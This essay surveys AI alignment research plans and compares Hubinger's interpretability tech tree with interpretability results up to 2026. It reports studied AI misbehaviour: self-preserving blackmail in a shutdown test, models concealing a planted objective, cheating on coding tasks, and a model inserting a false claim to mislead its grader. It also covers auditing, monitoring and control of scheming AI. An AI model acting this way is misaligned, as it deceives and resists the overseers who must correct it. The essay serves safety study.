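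A reader also asked why the tree has no separate level for inspecting a finished deceptive model. Hubinger had combined this with level 7 because he suspected that the only realistic way to understand such a model is to understand how it was trained. The reader pointed out that his argument showed only that understanding training would be enough, not that it was necessary. If there is another way, the tree is missing a node that researchers could work on now.

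The remaining exchanges were about shortcuts. One reader suggested training an AI to imitate human interpretability researchers and having it examine every part of a model, which would turn level 1 into level 4. Someone replied that this works only if the unexplained parts are about as easy to understand as the explained ones. Another reader thought level 8 was more than developers need, because they could prevent deception instead of removing it. Hubinger agreed and said level 6 should be enough.

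### Six other plans

Other alignment researchers' plans cover quite different things. The Foresight Institute released its map of routes to secure AI in 2025. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (Hilton, 2024) is a diagram of the theoretical work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. Charlie Steiner used an imaginary tree in *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023) to think about safety research that also helps people build dangerous AI. Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, listed what an AI developer needs to accomplish in *The Checklist* (2024). John Wentworth has revised his research plan every year, for example in *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022). In 2026, Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen drafted a roadmap for AI companies to accompany AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario of how the world could handle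 advanced AI.

| Plan | What a node is | What an arrow means | Dates | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight Institute | a goal, capability, challenge or possible solution | one item breaks down into others, or runs into them as obstacles | none | researchers, funders, policymakers |
| ARC | a research problem | solving one should help solve the other | none | readers of ARC's papers |
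| Steiner | a technology | having one makes the other faster to reach | none | researchers choosing projects |
| Bowman | a goal for an AI developer | no arrows; goals fall due before models reach a given capability | none for the goals | Anthropic or a similar company |
| Wentworth | a problem that blocks many routes to alignment | those routes need a solution to it | forecasts but no deadlines | Wentworth and his collaborators |
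| Greenblatt and Larsen | a phase or a decision | a capability threshold or other condition leads to the next phase | none for the phases | a responsible company in the lead |

### Trees of problems and technologies

The full title of the Foresight Institute's map is the Secure Multipolar AI Tech Tree. "Multipolar" means that many people and organisations have powerful AI, with none in overall control. The map's five goals are a cooperative AI ecosystem, privacy-preserving collaboration, secure and robust AI, transparent and verifiable AI, and aligned AI agents. Each goal has capabilities under it, each capability leads to open challenges, and each challenge leads to possible solutions. The capabilities under privacy-preserving collaboration, for example, include ways for several organisations to train a model together without pooling their data. One of the map's challenges is that several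 AI agents learning together may become selfish or unstable instead of cooperating.

The map is closer to a directory than to a dependency tree, because its links organise the subject but show little about the order of work. A funder can use it to find out which companies work on private computation, but not whether that work has to come before anything else.

The map may also leave out something its goals depend on. One reader asked what would stop somebody from building a powerful AI outside the cooperative system. Another put the question to the map's chatbot, which answered that no technical or governance scheme could currently guarantee that nobody would. If the whole approach fails without such a guarantee, the problem of how to provide one belongs near the top of the map.

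ARC's diagram does contain claims about research, although its arrows mean only that solving one problem "should help" with another. The problem at the top is how to design AI systems that try to do what their operators want, using methods that still work as AI improves. The two problems below it are keeping a system aligned in situations unlike its training and getting it to report what it believes rather than what it predicts a person would think.

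ARC hopes to make progress on both with "heuristic explanations". These would be mathematical explanations of a network's behaviour that a computer could find and use automatically, and they would not have to meet the standard of a proof. One use is to estimate the chance of very rare behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a thoroughly scrambled 60-bit code computed from its input has one particular value. Finding such an input could be practically impossible, but treating the code as random gives an estimated chance of 1 in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. Another use is to detect when a model produces a report in an abnormal way, for instance because somebody has tampered with the sensors that people rely on.

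According to a footnote to the diagram, sometimes all the subproblems need solving and sometimes solving any one is enough. The difference affects which subproblem to try first, but readers have to work out which case applies to each arrow.

ARC has also tested one of its arrows. In an experiment on small language models, a method inspired by heuristic explanations estimated the chance of rare outputs better than random sampling did, which supports the claim that heuristic explanations can help. It did no better than methods that search for inputs that trigger the output, though ARC points out that such searches fail in some theoretical cases, like that of the scrambled code.

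The main criticism in the comments was that too much depends on the bottom node. The critic compared the diagram to one Stephen Wolfram might draw, with all of physics resting on his ideas about cellular automata, which are simple computer programs. Such a diagram can be coherent and still give no evidence that the bottom node will support the rest. The critic liked much of ARC's work but worried about "too much backchaining", and wanted theory to start from real networks. The diagram's two branches are also less independent than they look. Estimating rare behaviour and noticing abnormal reports both rely on heuristic explanations, so both branches fail if nobody finds a workable kind.

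Hilton called this probably the best critique of ARC's agenda since the work on heuristic explanations began. In the discussion on ARC's post, he distinguished four versions of the bottom node. He was comfortable defending the broadest, that explanations should be mathematical rather than just stories people find convincing. He was less sure of the narrower ones, and thought ARC had spent too much effort on the narrowest, a particular list of properties that explanations should satisfy. The broadest version is easier to defend but vaguer, since almost any mathematical progress on explaining networks would count as reaching it.

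Steiner considers something the other trees leave out, that a result may help people the researcher would rather not help. He imagines a game in which players unlock technologies from left to right, faster when they already have related ones. Yellow nodes are superintelligent AI that turns out well, and red nodes are superintelligent AI that turns out badly. As soon as either kind becomes possible, the hastiest researchers start building it. The player wants humanity to reach a yellow node first, while other players want profit, knowledge, or the nearest superintelligence of either colour.

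In this game, research is "dual-use" if it is an important prerequisite for both good and bad technologies. Steiner's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers developed it as alignment work, and it also made AI products more valuable. Another is making AI systems reliable on unusual inputs. A researcher may want this for one part of an alignment strategy, while others may use it to build more capable systems and ignore the rest of the strategy.

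The total size of the AI industry is a poor guide to how much a single alignment researcher can affect AI capabilities. Steiner put the number of AI workers at about 300,000 and the number of alignment researchers at about 300. But he counted only about 50 papers on this kind of reliability at a major machine learning conference in 2022, so one good paper would be about a fiftieth of that work. Few of those papers were relevant to superintelligence, and after allowing for that, he guessed that the effective number of competitors was about 10.

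Steiner's rules complicate the popular method of valuing a result by how many others it unlocks. Some of those others count against it, so the most widely useful result might be the worst one to publish. He does not draw an actual tree with coloured nodes, and he admits that people might find other ways of planning more useful. He recognises that nobody knows the tree well enough to plan long chains of research, and suggests looking a few steps ahead and writing short stories about how others might use the work.

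### Plans that follow AI capabilities

Bowman divides his plan into three chapters according to what the best AI models can do. In the first, no model can yet replace people in every job that can be done remotely. In the second, the best models are starting to do so and are speeding up research, but are not dramatically better than people in most fields. In the third, they are broadly superhuman. He lists about twenty goals for the first chapter and six for the second. The third has none, because he thinks that by then it would probably be too late to recover from a major mistake.

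This plan has no calendar deadlines, but several of its tasks are due by the time the developer's models reach a certain stage. For example, Anthropic classifies models by the level of safeguards they need, and Bowman wants good tests for the fourth level to be ready by the time models reach the third, and tests for the fifth by the time they reach the fourth. Such tests take many attempts to get right, so developers have to start while the work still seems premature.

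The most important dependency is that developers must align early human-level AI well enough to trust it with research before it can do much of the work of aligning its far more capable successors. Bowman warns that the time between these two steps could end abruptly if AI research speeds up enough.

Interpretability has a smaller role in Bowman's plan than in Hubinger's tree. Bowman describes it as one of Anthropic's main bets and hopes it will supply some of the strongest evidence that a model is safe. But he expects developers to rely mainly on stress tests of their safeguards unless interpretability succeeds almost perfectly. Hubinger treats good interpretability tools as close to indispensable, so the two plans can't both be right about how much depends on them.

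Bowman takes the list of goals more seriously than the division into chapters, which assumes that danger rises fairly predictably with capability. Some goals depend on other people. For example, he wants several widely trusted outside organisations to judge whether a model is safe, and calls their absence the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic can't directly address.

Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap is also organised by capability, but it includes many more decisions. It belongs to a family of plans for different political conditions. The main *AI 2040* scenario is Plan A, in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project presents this as a recommendation and not a prediction. The roadmap is for Plan C, in which governments do much less and a company with responsible leaders is one to twelve months ahead of its competitors. It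 has four phases:

1. Preparation lasts until AI speeds up the labour that goes into AI research about threefold.
2. In the next phase, the company guards against AI systems that may be scheming while getting as much useful safety work from them as it can.
3. The company then pauses and spends most of its lead on making its AI safe enough to take over the work.
4. After the handoff, AI systems manage the development of their successors and make the strategic decisions.

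The pause normally begins at a threshold called Min-H, the lowest level of general ability at which an AI could safely take over if it were also aligned well enough. Waiting until then lets the company use more capable AI in its safety research. A second threshold, Max-C, is the highest level of ability at which the company can still control an AI, or can do so without losing most of the AI's usefulness.

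The roadmap also gives reasons to depart from this route. The company should consider pausing earlier if it can't control AI up to Min-H, or if it has a large enough lead to pause twice. It might continue past Min-H if its AI systems are still too weak to do the safety research and it can control stronger ones. If a handoff looks too dangerous, the company could let competitors overtake it and put all its resources into safety, or try to develop digital copies of human brains.

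Plans that react to results can do better than fixed sequences, as Coolen and colleagues found for projects with uncertain steps, and this roadmap specifies such reactions more fully than any of the other plans. But the company would have to recognise when it had reached each threshold. Min-H describes what an AI could do if it were well aligned and had some further narrow improvements, and nobody can observe that directly before doing the alignment and improvement work. The roadmap's writers call it a very rough draft and think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably still the most likely outcome of following it. They also expect companies to do something much less reasonable in practice.

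### One plan over four years

Wentworth's updates are a rare record of how a research plan changes. *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) proposes that researchers first clear up their confusion about how minds form abstract concepts and pursue goals, so that interpretability works reliably. They would then look through an AI's internal concepts for a good goal and direct the AI toward it.

The plan depends on natural abstraction, the idea that many different minds will learn the same concepts from the same environment. Wentworth's standard example is a gas in a box. Collisions between molecules quickly wipe out almost all information about where each one started. Only a few quantities, such as total energy, still help predict what the gas will do, so an alien or an AI studying the gas would have to use the same ones.

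He imagines many possible plans instead of trying to make this exact one happen. He looks for "robust bottlenecks", problems that block most of the plans, because he thinks they are also likely to block plans he hasn't thought of. Someone trying to build an electronic amplifier out of solid materials in 1940 could have followed this advice by learning to make prototypes quickly and to measure the electric fields inside them, without knowing which material would work. This approach is attractive when nobody knows how to reach the goal, but one person imagines all the plans, so a bottleneck the plans share may come from that person's way of thinking.

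*The Plan − 2022 Update*, the first published revision, reported a missed target. Wentworth had hoped to have efficient methods for computing natural abstractions in simulated environments by about mid-2022. He reported that attempts on the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, basically did not work, while a more limited attempt on an image-generating network went quite well. Theory had progressed faster than he expected and practical application a little slower, which he said might mean the theory was losing touch with reality. He also stopped assuming that AI should aim directly at human values, and decided that researchers would have to find out which goals an AI's internal concepts can express.

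By the end of 2023, he and David Lorell had developed "natural latents". A natural latent is a quantity that an observer can work out from any of several separate chunks of a system, and that accounts for everything the chunks reveal about one another. For two chunks *x*₁ and *x*₂ and a natural latent λ, the second condition is

P(*x*₁, *x*₂ | λ) = P(*x*₁ | λ) × P(*x*₂ | λ).

An observer can estimate the gas's energy from either half of the box. Once the observer knows the energy, one half gives almost no further information about a distant part of the other.

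They then tried to turn the theory into an image editor for making natural changes, such as moving one person's head. According to *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024), the attempt took three to four months, did not work very well and taught them very little. Wentworth called it a major mistake. He had also largely given up hoping that alignment researchers would soon settle on a shared approach, and put the chance of a good outcome below 50%. He and Lorell estimated that they would need to become three to four times as productive to be on track.

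His timelines had also changed. In 2021 he expected human-level AI in 10 to 15 years. By the end of 2024 he thought it would take about 10 years if the newest reasoning models were overhyped. If they were not, he thought AI would be able to improve itself in two to three years. He leaned toward thinking they were overhyped, in which case he expected a slump in AI within a year or so. There was no slump in 2025 or 2026, which by his own reasoning makes the shorter estimate more likely.

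*The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) keeps the same goal and the same bottleneck. Wentworth describes natural latents as a first foothold and says he doesn't know what the next will be. He is looking at physical systems to find what makes some concepts suit them, and at neural networks to find general rules about how they store what they learn. One commenter thought progress looked slow compared with the productivity Wentworth had said he needed.

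The central claim has stayed the same for four years while almost everything around it has changed. This could mean that Wentworth found a real bottleneck, or that nothing in those years could have counted against the claim. The image editor's failure didn't count against it, because he blamed the project's design. The clearest refutation would be someone aligning a powerful AI without the theory.

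### Whether anyone used the plans

Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* has had the most visible influence. Dozens of later posts and comments link to it, some of them by Hubinger himself. They include a 2024 strategy curriculum from MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, a guide to careers in AI safety, and an interpretability research agenda called *Sparsify*. A 2023 project on small language models used his term "training process transparency" in its title. One reader who was not excited about further interpretability research still referred people to the tree because it shows how far current methods are from the important goals.

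People taught from the tree and used its terms. There is no public record of a funder or research team choosing a project because of one of its arrows, and the people who linked to it may have planned to do the same work anyway.

The evidence for ARC and Wentworth is different because they both wrote the plans and did the research. ARC sends visitors to its diagram for an overview of its recent work, and in 2026 it was still working on formal explanations of how networks behave, a topic close to the diagram's bottom node. But most of the papers on the diagram came out before it did, so it mainly describes choices ARC had already made. Wentworth's work on natural latents follows directly from his chosen bottleneck. He also tries to write plans that depend only on his own actions and on what others will predictably do, since he thinks many plans fail because they assume a "we" that will never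 follow them.

Bowman's list draws on many discussions among Anthropic's leaders and staff, and he published it with the company's permission. He says it contains no firm commitments and that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few major points. The list is good evidence of what people at Anthropic were thinking about in September 2024, but it isn't evidence that a budget or hiring decision changed because of it.

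There is even less evidence of how the remaining plans have been used. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, paid for the final version of the Foresight Institute's map, but no published grant or project cites the map as its reason. Editors at LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and reasoning, promoted Steiner's post, and one reader welcomed the tree as an improvement on picturing safety and capabilities as two fuel tanks that research fills at different rates. No project cites the tree as the reason for a decision to publish or withhold a result.

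No AI company has publicly adopted Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap, which is very new. In the Effective Altruism Forum's *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, one reader wondered who the main scenario was for, saying that politicians would probably find much of it too strange to be persuasive.

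## How interpretability advanced from 2020 to 2026, compared with the 2022 tree

Four years after Hubinger drew his tree, researchers had partial results on most of its eight levels but had finished none. Several of the most useful results concerned problems in the upper half of the tree, even though researchers still could not explain most of what happens inside a model.

| Level | Closest result by mid-2026 | What is missing |
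|---|---|---|
| 1. Parts of a trained model | diagrams of single computations in large models (2025) | explanations of most parts of most models |
| 2. How those parts developed | a sudden change in training explained (2022); one odd behaviour traced to faulty data (2026) | reasons for most of what changes in training |
| 3. Tools that survive training on their output | nothing reliable | evidence that a tool's readings stay true |
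| 4. The whole of a non-deceptive model | three of four teams found a planted objective (2025) | reliable answers when nothing is there |
| 5. How whole-model properties developed | signs of planted misalignment followed through training (2026) | cases where nobody knew what to look for |
| 6. Whole-model tools that survive training | nothing close | levels 3 and 4, among other things |
| 7. Detecting deception as it develops | a model caught misleading its grader (2026) | any assurance about what the tools miss |
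| 8. Training deception away | nothing close | levels 6 and 7, among other things |

### Level 1: explaining parts of a trained model

In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues began publishing explanations of small parts of an image-recognition network, such as neurons that respond to curves. Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* gives this work and similar work on language models as examples of level 1 done well.

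By 2025, Anthropic could trace some computations in a commercial language model. Its researchers broke the model's activity into features, estimated how strongly each feature affected later ones on a particular prompt, and drew the result as a diagram called an attribution graph. Jack Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", it already represented possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", before it began the second line. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports signs of the same planning in the later Claude Opus 4.6.

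An attribution graph explains what happened on one prompt, which is much less than explaining most of the main parts of most models. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is evidence of an obstacle besides scale, which Hubinger thought was the only one. It is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while commercial language models have billions.

The networks that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read the list one number at a time and keep a running record *h*, which contains one activation for each neuron. After reading a number *x*, the network replaces *h* with

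ReLU(*Wh* + *vx*),

where *W* and *v* contain weights and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. After the last number, another set of weights converts *h* into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the answer. ARC analysed three of these networks:

| Neurons | Length of list | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | full |
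| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less full |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | partial |

ARC has an unusually exact standard for a "full" explanation. The explanation has to let researchers work out the network's accuracy from its weights, instead of measuring it on examples. ARC then adds up the explanation's "surprise" in bits, which comes from each check of the weights that could have come out differently and from any accuracy the explanation doesn't account for. The explanation is full if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. For the smallest network, checking the signs and sizes of the weights adds 14 bits, comparing coefficients in the formula for its output adds 4, and finding that two pairs of coefficients agree to within one part in 2,048 adds about 22. The total is 40 bits, which ARC thinks plausibly matches the amount of optimisation.

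In the 432-parameter network, ARC worked out roughly what five of the 16 neurons do. One stores the largest number so far, not counting the latest. Another stores how far the latest number exceeds that maximum. The other three compare the latest number with the largest so far, and two of them leave out one particular earlier number. Leaving out the largest number reveals the second largest, and ARC used this idea to build by hand a network that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the handmade one.

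Readers worked on the problem in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One found that the network seems to encode its answer in two different ways, depending on whether the second-largest number comes before or after the largest. Someone replied that the readers' account was getting close, but that a real estimate of accuracy would have to be based on patterns derived from the weights, not just observed.

Level 1 is less demanding than ARC's standard, since Hubinger wanted a robust understanding of the main parts, not a complete account. But five of 16 neurons is still less than half. The network is also so small that a few determined people should have been able to understand it if scale were the only obstacle.

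ARC considers fully understanding these tiny networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models, because language models can easily do the same tasks. This dependency is also open to doubt, since a small network may have to squeeze its method into too few neurons, while a large one has room for a cleaner method. ARC's handmade version, which is easy to explain, uses 22 neurons instead of 16.

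### Level 2: explaining how the parts developed

The best early result on level 2, which came before the tree, was Olsson and colleagues' discovery that transformers suddenly learn to continue repeated patterns. They traced this ability to "induction heads", a kind of attention head (a part of the model that moves information between positions in a text). Some induction heads also match patterns across languages. Hubinger suggested looking for similar sudden changes behind more complex behaviour.

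In August 2022, Neel Nanda published an analysis of a small network that first memorised the answers to arithmetic problems and, much later in training, suddenly learned the general rule. He worked out the finished network's method, then looked for it in earlier snapshots and found that the method had been forming gradually before the network's answers improved. He could do this only because he already understood the finished network, which illustrates why Hubinger called the arrow from level 1 to level 2 a hard dependency.

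Researchers have learned less about training in large models. The Transformer news article *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that Anthropic found that internal representations of concepts like "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger as it trained the model. Tim Hua, who worked on a similar project, places this growth in post-training, when developers turn a system that predicts text into an assistant. This establishes roughly when the change happened, but level 2 also requires knowing what in the training caused it.

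In all three cases, the researchers could recognise something in the model at one moment, which is all the arrow requires. They didn't need explanations for most of the model's parts. The arrow therefore seems right for any single property, but it doesn't mean the field has to finish level 1 before starting on level 2.

### Level 3: tools that survive training on their output

If developers train a model against an interpretability tool, the model may learn to evade the tool instead of changing its behaviour. Many safety researchers therefore want developers to keep some tools out of training as an independent check.

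Developers still have no general method whose readings they could safely train on. Hubinger expected level 3 to need level 2, and level 2 is unfinished, so the lack of progress on level 3 fits his tree. But this is only weak evidence for that dependency, because level 3 might be difficult for other reasons.

### Level 4: the auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the kind of auditing game that Hubinger had recommended. To give a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective, they first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, but others were dangerous, such as scoring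 answers lower if they tell people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. The successful teams could examine the model's internals and training data, and they used sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the data. The team that failed could only prompt the model.

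The successful teams had an advantage that real auditors may not have, because the training data contained invented documents describing what they were looking for. Real misalignment may come from a few obscure documents, or from none in particular. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the interpretability tools in its earlier experiments worked by helping auditors trace odd behaviour back to the misaligned data. Trenton Bricken and colleagues later gave the same job to AI agents, which could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own data but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. The autoencoder may therefore have served partly as a complicated way of searching the data.

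The teams succeeded while levels 1 to 3 were unfinished, which is consistent with Hubinger's arrows because he had said that people could work on level 4 directly. Finding a planted objective is also easier than what level 4 requires, because the teams had to find something that was there, while a developer about to release a model mostly wants to know that nothing is there. Testing whether a team can establish that would require a series of models, some with no planted objective, and counting both false alarms and misses.

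The model does not fit neatly into level 4 either, because that level covers only models that aren't deceptive. It hid its objective and acted on beliefs about how training works, somewhat like a deceptively aligned model. But it concealed things because researchers had trained it to, and it may have been worse at this than a model that had developed the strategy on its own.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

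Later in 2025, Lindsey's team used steering to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested, which raised its measured misalignment from 0% to about 8%. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* describes the experiment.

To make a steering vector, researchers can run a model on two prompts that differ in one respect and subtract one set of activations from the other. In Hua's example, the model is told in one prompt that the scenario is fictional and in the other that it is real. The vector that worked best came from a single pair of prompts, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better.

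The 8% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. Subtracting a vector can have side effects, and the DeepMind team considers verifying that a change comes from test awareness a core difficulty. Hua also notes that suppressing the awareness only sometimes increased misaligned responses. But the result gave Anthropic a good reason not to take the 0% at face value.

Hubinger's tree has no place for this result because its nodes are kinds of understanding, and Lindsey's team understood very little about how the model recognised tests. They knew that one concept was making the model's test behaviour less reliable as evidence, and they could weaken that concept. This took only a small part of what level 1 requires, yet it helped with one of the problems Hubinger worried about most, a model whose good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

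### Natural language autoencoders

A steering vector requires somebody to have a concept in mind already. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed a method that can suggest concepts nobody has thought of. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. The researchers train both to reduce the average of

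‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²,

where *h* is the original activation, as a list of numbers, and *ĥ* is the rebuilt one. If the second copy can rebuild the activation well, the text must contain much of the same information.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the second copy always outputs the average activation and 1 if its output is always exactly right. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

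Text can score well on this measure without being true or readable, and in some early runs it became gibberish while the score improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on descriptions by another Claude model, which they had asked to read passages and imagine what a language model would be processing internally at the end of each one. The finished systems still invent details. For instance, when the model was reading about Korean history, an explanation named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Statements are more reliable when they describe general themes rather than specifics, and when they recur at neighbouring points in the text.

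The researchers therefore use the explanations as leads and check them in other ways. For the rabbit couplet, they edited the explanation to describe a mouse, converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's activity. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes, although the steering worked only about half the time.

One of these leads let the researchers answer a level 2 question, why a behaviour developed, without following the training step by step. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another foreign language. The explanations mentioned the foreign language long before the model used it, as if the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the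 reply in the original language.

The method also improved on the earlier auditing results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents the model with the hidden objective, but not its training data. Agents with a natural language autoencoder found the objective in 12–15% of attempts, while those without one succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The autoencoder's own training data also lacked the invented documents, but the autoencoder started as a copy of the model, so it had some implicit knowledge of them.

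This is an advance, because success in the game had previously depended on incriminating documents, but an auditor that misses the objective at least 85% of the time is too unreliable to justify declaring a model safe. The result also depended on which layer the researchers chose. The output of autoencoders trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models at all, though it did mention some of the odd preferences.

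The explanations also suggest that models recognise tests more often than their written reasoning shows. Anthropic found signs of test awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The researchers examined 50 random points in each response and counted the response if the explanation at any point mentioned a test. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing situations, but they don't measure how strongly the model suspected a test. The measure fell when researchers made the tests more realistic or steered the model away from test awareness, as it should if it is tracking something real.

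### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's other new method of 2026 is cheaper and gives a list of single words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which finds the words that a model's internal activity would make it more likely to say, either now or later. For each layer, the researchers calculate

*J* = E[∂*f*(*t*′) / ∂*h*(*t*)], with *t*′ ≥ *t*.

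Here *h*(*t*) is the layer's activation at position *t* in the text, and *f*(*t*′) is the final layer's activation at the same or a later position. The derivative measures how much a small change in *h*(*t*) would change *f*(*t*′). E is the average over many positions and 1,000 texts. Multiplying an activation by *J* and then applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary.

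The activity's effect on any one text depends on how the model is using the idea there. Averaging over many texts shows which words the activity would make more likely in general.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed the word "spider", which appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the model's internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", its answer changed from 8 to 6, which showed that the lens had found an intermediate step the model was using.

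The researchers then returned to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens early in the prompt. When the researchers removed the patterns for these and similar words, the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 in 180 runs to 13 in 180. This result, obtained with a different method, supports the conclusion of the earlier steering experiment. But in most of the altered runs the model still refused and gave ethical reasons, so its awareness of being tested explains only part of its good behaviour.

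They also examined the model from the auditing game. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even when the prompt was a multiplication problem, and never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. The researchers knew which words to look for, but an auditor who didn't would have had to pick them out from ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant".

Outside tests of the lens have not all gone well. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compared it with the logit lens, an older method that applies the model's last step directly to earlier layers. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers of the smallest GPT-2 model and at 22 of 23 layers of the next size up. Anthropic's researchers worked mainly with much larger models and say they don't know how their findings depend on model size. The failure therefore gives more reason to doubt that the lens works on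 every model than to doubt the experiments on Claude.

### Levels 5 to 8

The Jacobian lens has also produced something resembling a level 5 result. Anthropic's researchers applied it to a model that colleagues had trained to cheat on coding tasks, which had also made the model more broadly misaligned. They compared four versions: one with ordinary training, one that had read invented documents about cheating, one that had then practised on coding tasks, and one that had then received safety training. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "fake" and "secretly" were essentially absent from the first version. They appeared after the documents alone, before any practice at cheating. They became more common after the practice, and safety training reduced but did not eliminate them.

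This shows roughly which stage of training produced a hidden tendency. Level 5 would require doing this for properties that nobody planted, including ones for which researchers have no word list.

Level 6 requires tools that still work when training puts direct pressure on a model to fool them, and the closest experiment did not apply that pressure. Researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better even without interruptions, and words such as "honest" appeared in the lens. When the researchers removed the patterns for such words, the model's score on a test of deception rose from 0.05 to 0.23, which undid part of the improvement. The lens was still informative after this training, but the researchers had trained the model on what it wrote, not on what the lens showed.

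The most striking case for level 7 comes from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. One task prohibited macros, which are shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code. The model used one anyway and added a line to its program saying that it hadn't. It wrote nothing about why, but the natural language autoencoder's explanations described the line as a trick to mislead the grader.

Researchers had caught a model being deceptive during training, the subject of level 7. But they could also have found the false line by reading the program. The autoencoder added evidence about the line's purpose. The method generates about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for every activation, so running it on everything a model does in training would take far too much computation.

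The Jacobian lens takes little enough compute to run widely, but well-practised skills seem to bypass the activity it can read. When researchers changed the pattern for "Spanish" to "French", Claude gave the wrong name for the language of a passage but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that deception might also bypass this activity if a model had practised it enough.

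Level 8 has no comparable result. Developers can try to train deception out of a model, but without levels 6 and 7 they have no reliable way to tell whether the training removed the deception or only hid it.

### How well the arrows held up

This history shows that people can do useful work on the higher levels before finishing the lower ones. That would refute the arrows if they meant the lower levels had to be finished first, but Hubinger claimed only that *really solving* a higher level requires really solving the levels it depends on. Nobody has really solved any of them, so his claim remains untested.

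It would also be hard to test, because he never gave a measure of "really solved". ARC has shown that a measure is possible, but by its standard, researchers had not fully explained a network with 432 parameters. Success in 12–15% of attempts on one model would not count as solving level 4 by any reasonable measure.

Hubinger's weaker prediction, that progress on lower levels speeds up work on higher ones, has mixed support. In one supporting case, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and rigged a tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoder's explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that, rather than being deliberately deceptive. An attribution graph then showed features for "ends with 91" outweighing the tool's result. Hubinger had argued that people who can't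 explain a model's individual parts will easily fool themselves about the whole model, and here explaining the parts helped researchers check a claim about the model's intentions.

The steering of Sonnet 4.5 counts against the prediction, because years of work on features didn't produce a better vector than two prompts did. Natural language autoencoders don't rely on explanations of individual parts either, although researchers use such explanations to check them.

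Hubinger advised that the lowest levels were probably the most important to work on. Researchers got much of the best evidence about current models without following this advice, so it looks doubtful as a way to get useful evidence. It could still be right for guaranteeing that no part of a model is dangerous, because none of the new tools can rule out what it fails to detect.

It is also impossible to say how much of this would have happened without the tree. Hubinger helped run the 2025 auditing game and develop the natural language autoencoders, so at least one person who believed in the tree worked on the results closest to its upper levels. But he had proposed auditing games before he drew the tree, and might have pursued them without it.

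## Tests of one assumed prerequisite: superposition and sparse autoencoders

When Hubinger drew his tree in June 2022, he named scale as the only obstacle to explaining the parts of a model. Many interpretability researchers soon came to believe there was another obstacle. They thought networks stored concepts so mixed together that nobody could learn much from individual neurons, so researchers had to separate the concepts first. This in effect added a new node below level 1, and nearly everything else in the tree depended on it.

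### How untangling came to look necessary

The belief began with polysemantic neurons, which seemed to respond to several unrelated things. A well-known example in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues suggested superposition as the explanation, and researchers at Anthropic developed the theory using small artificial networks in 2022.

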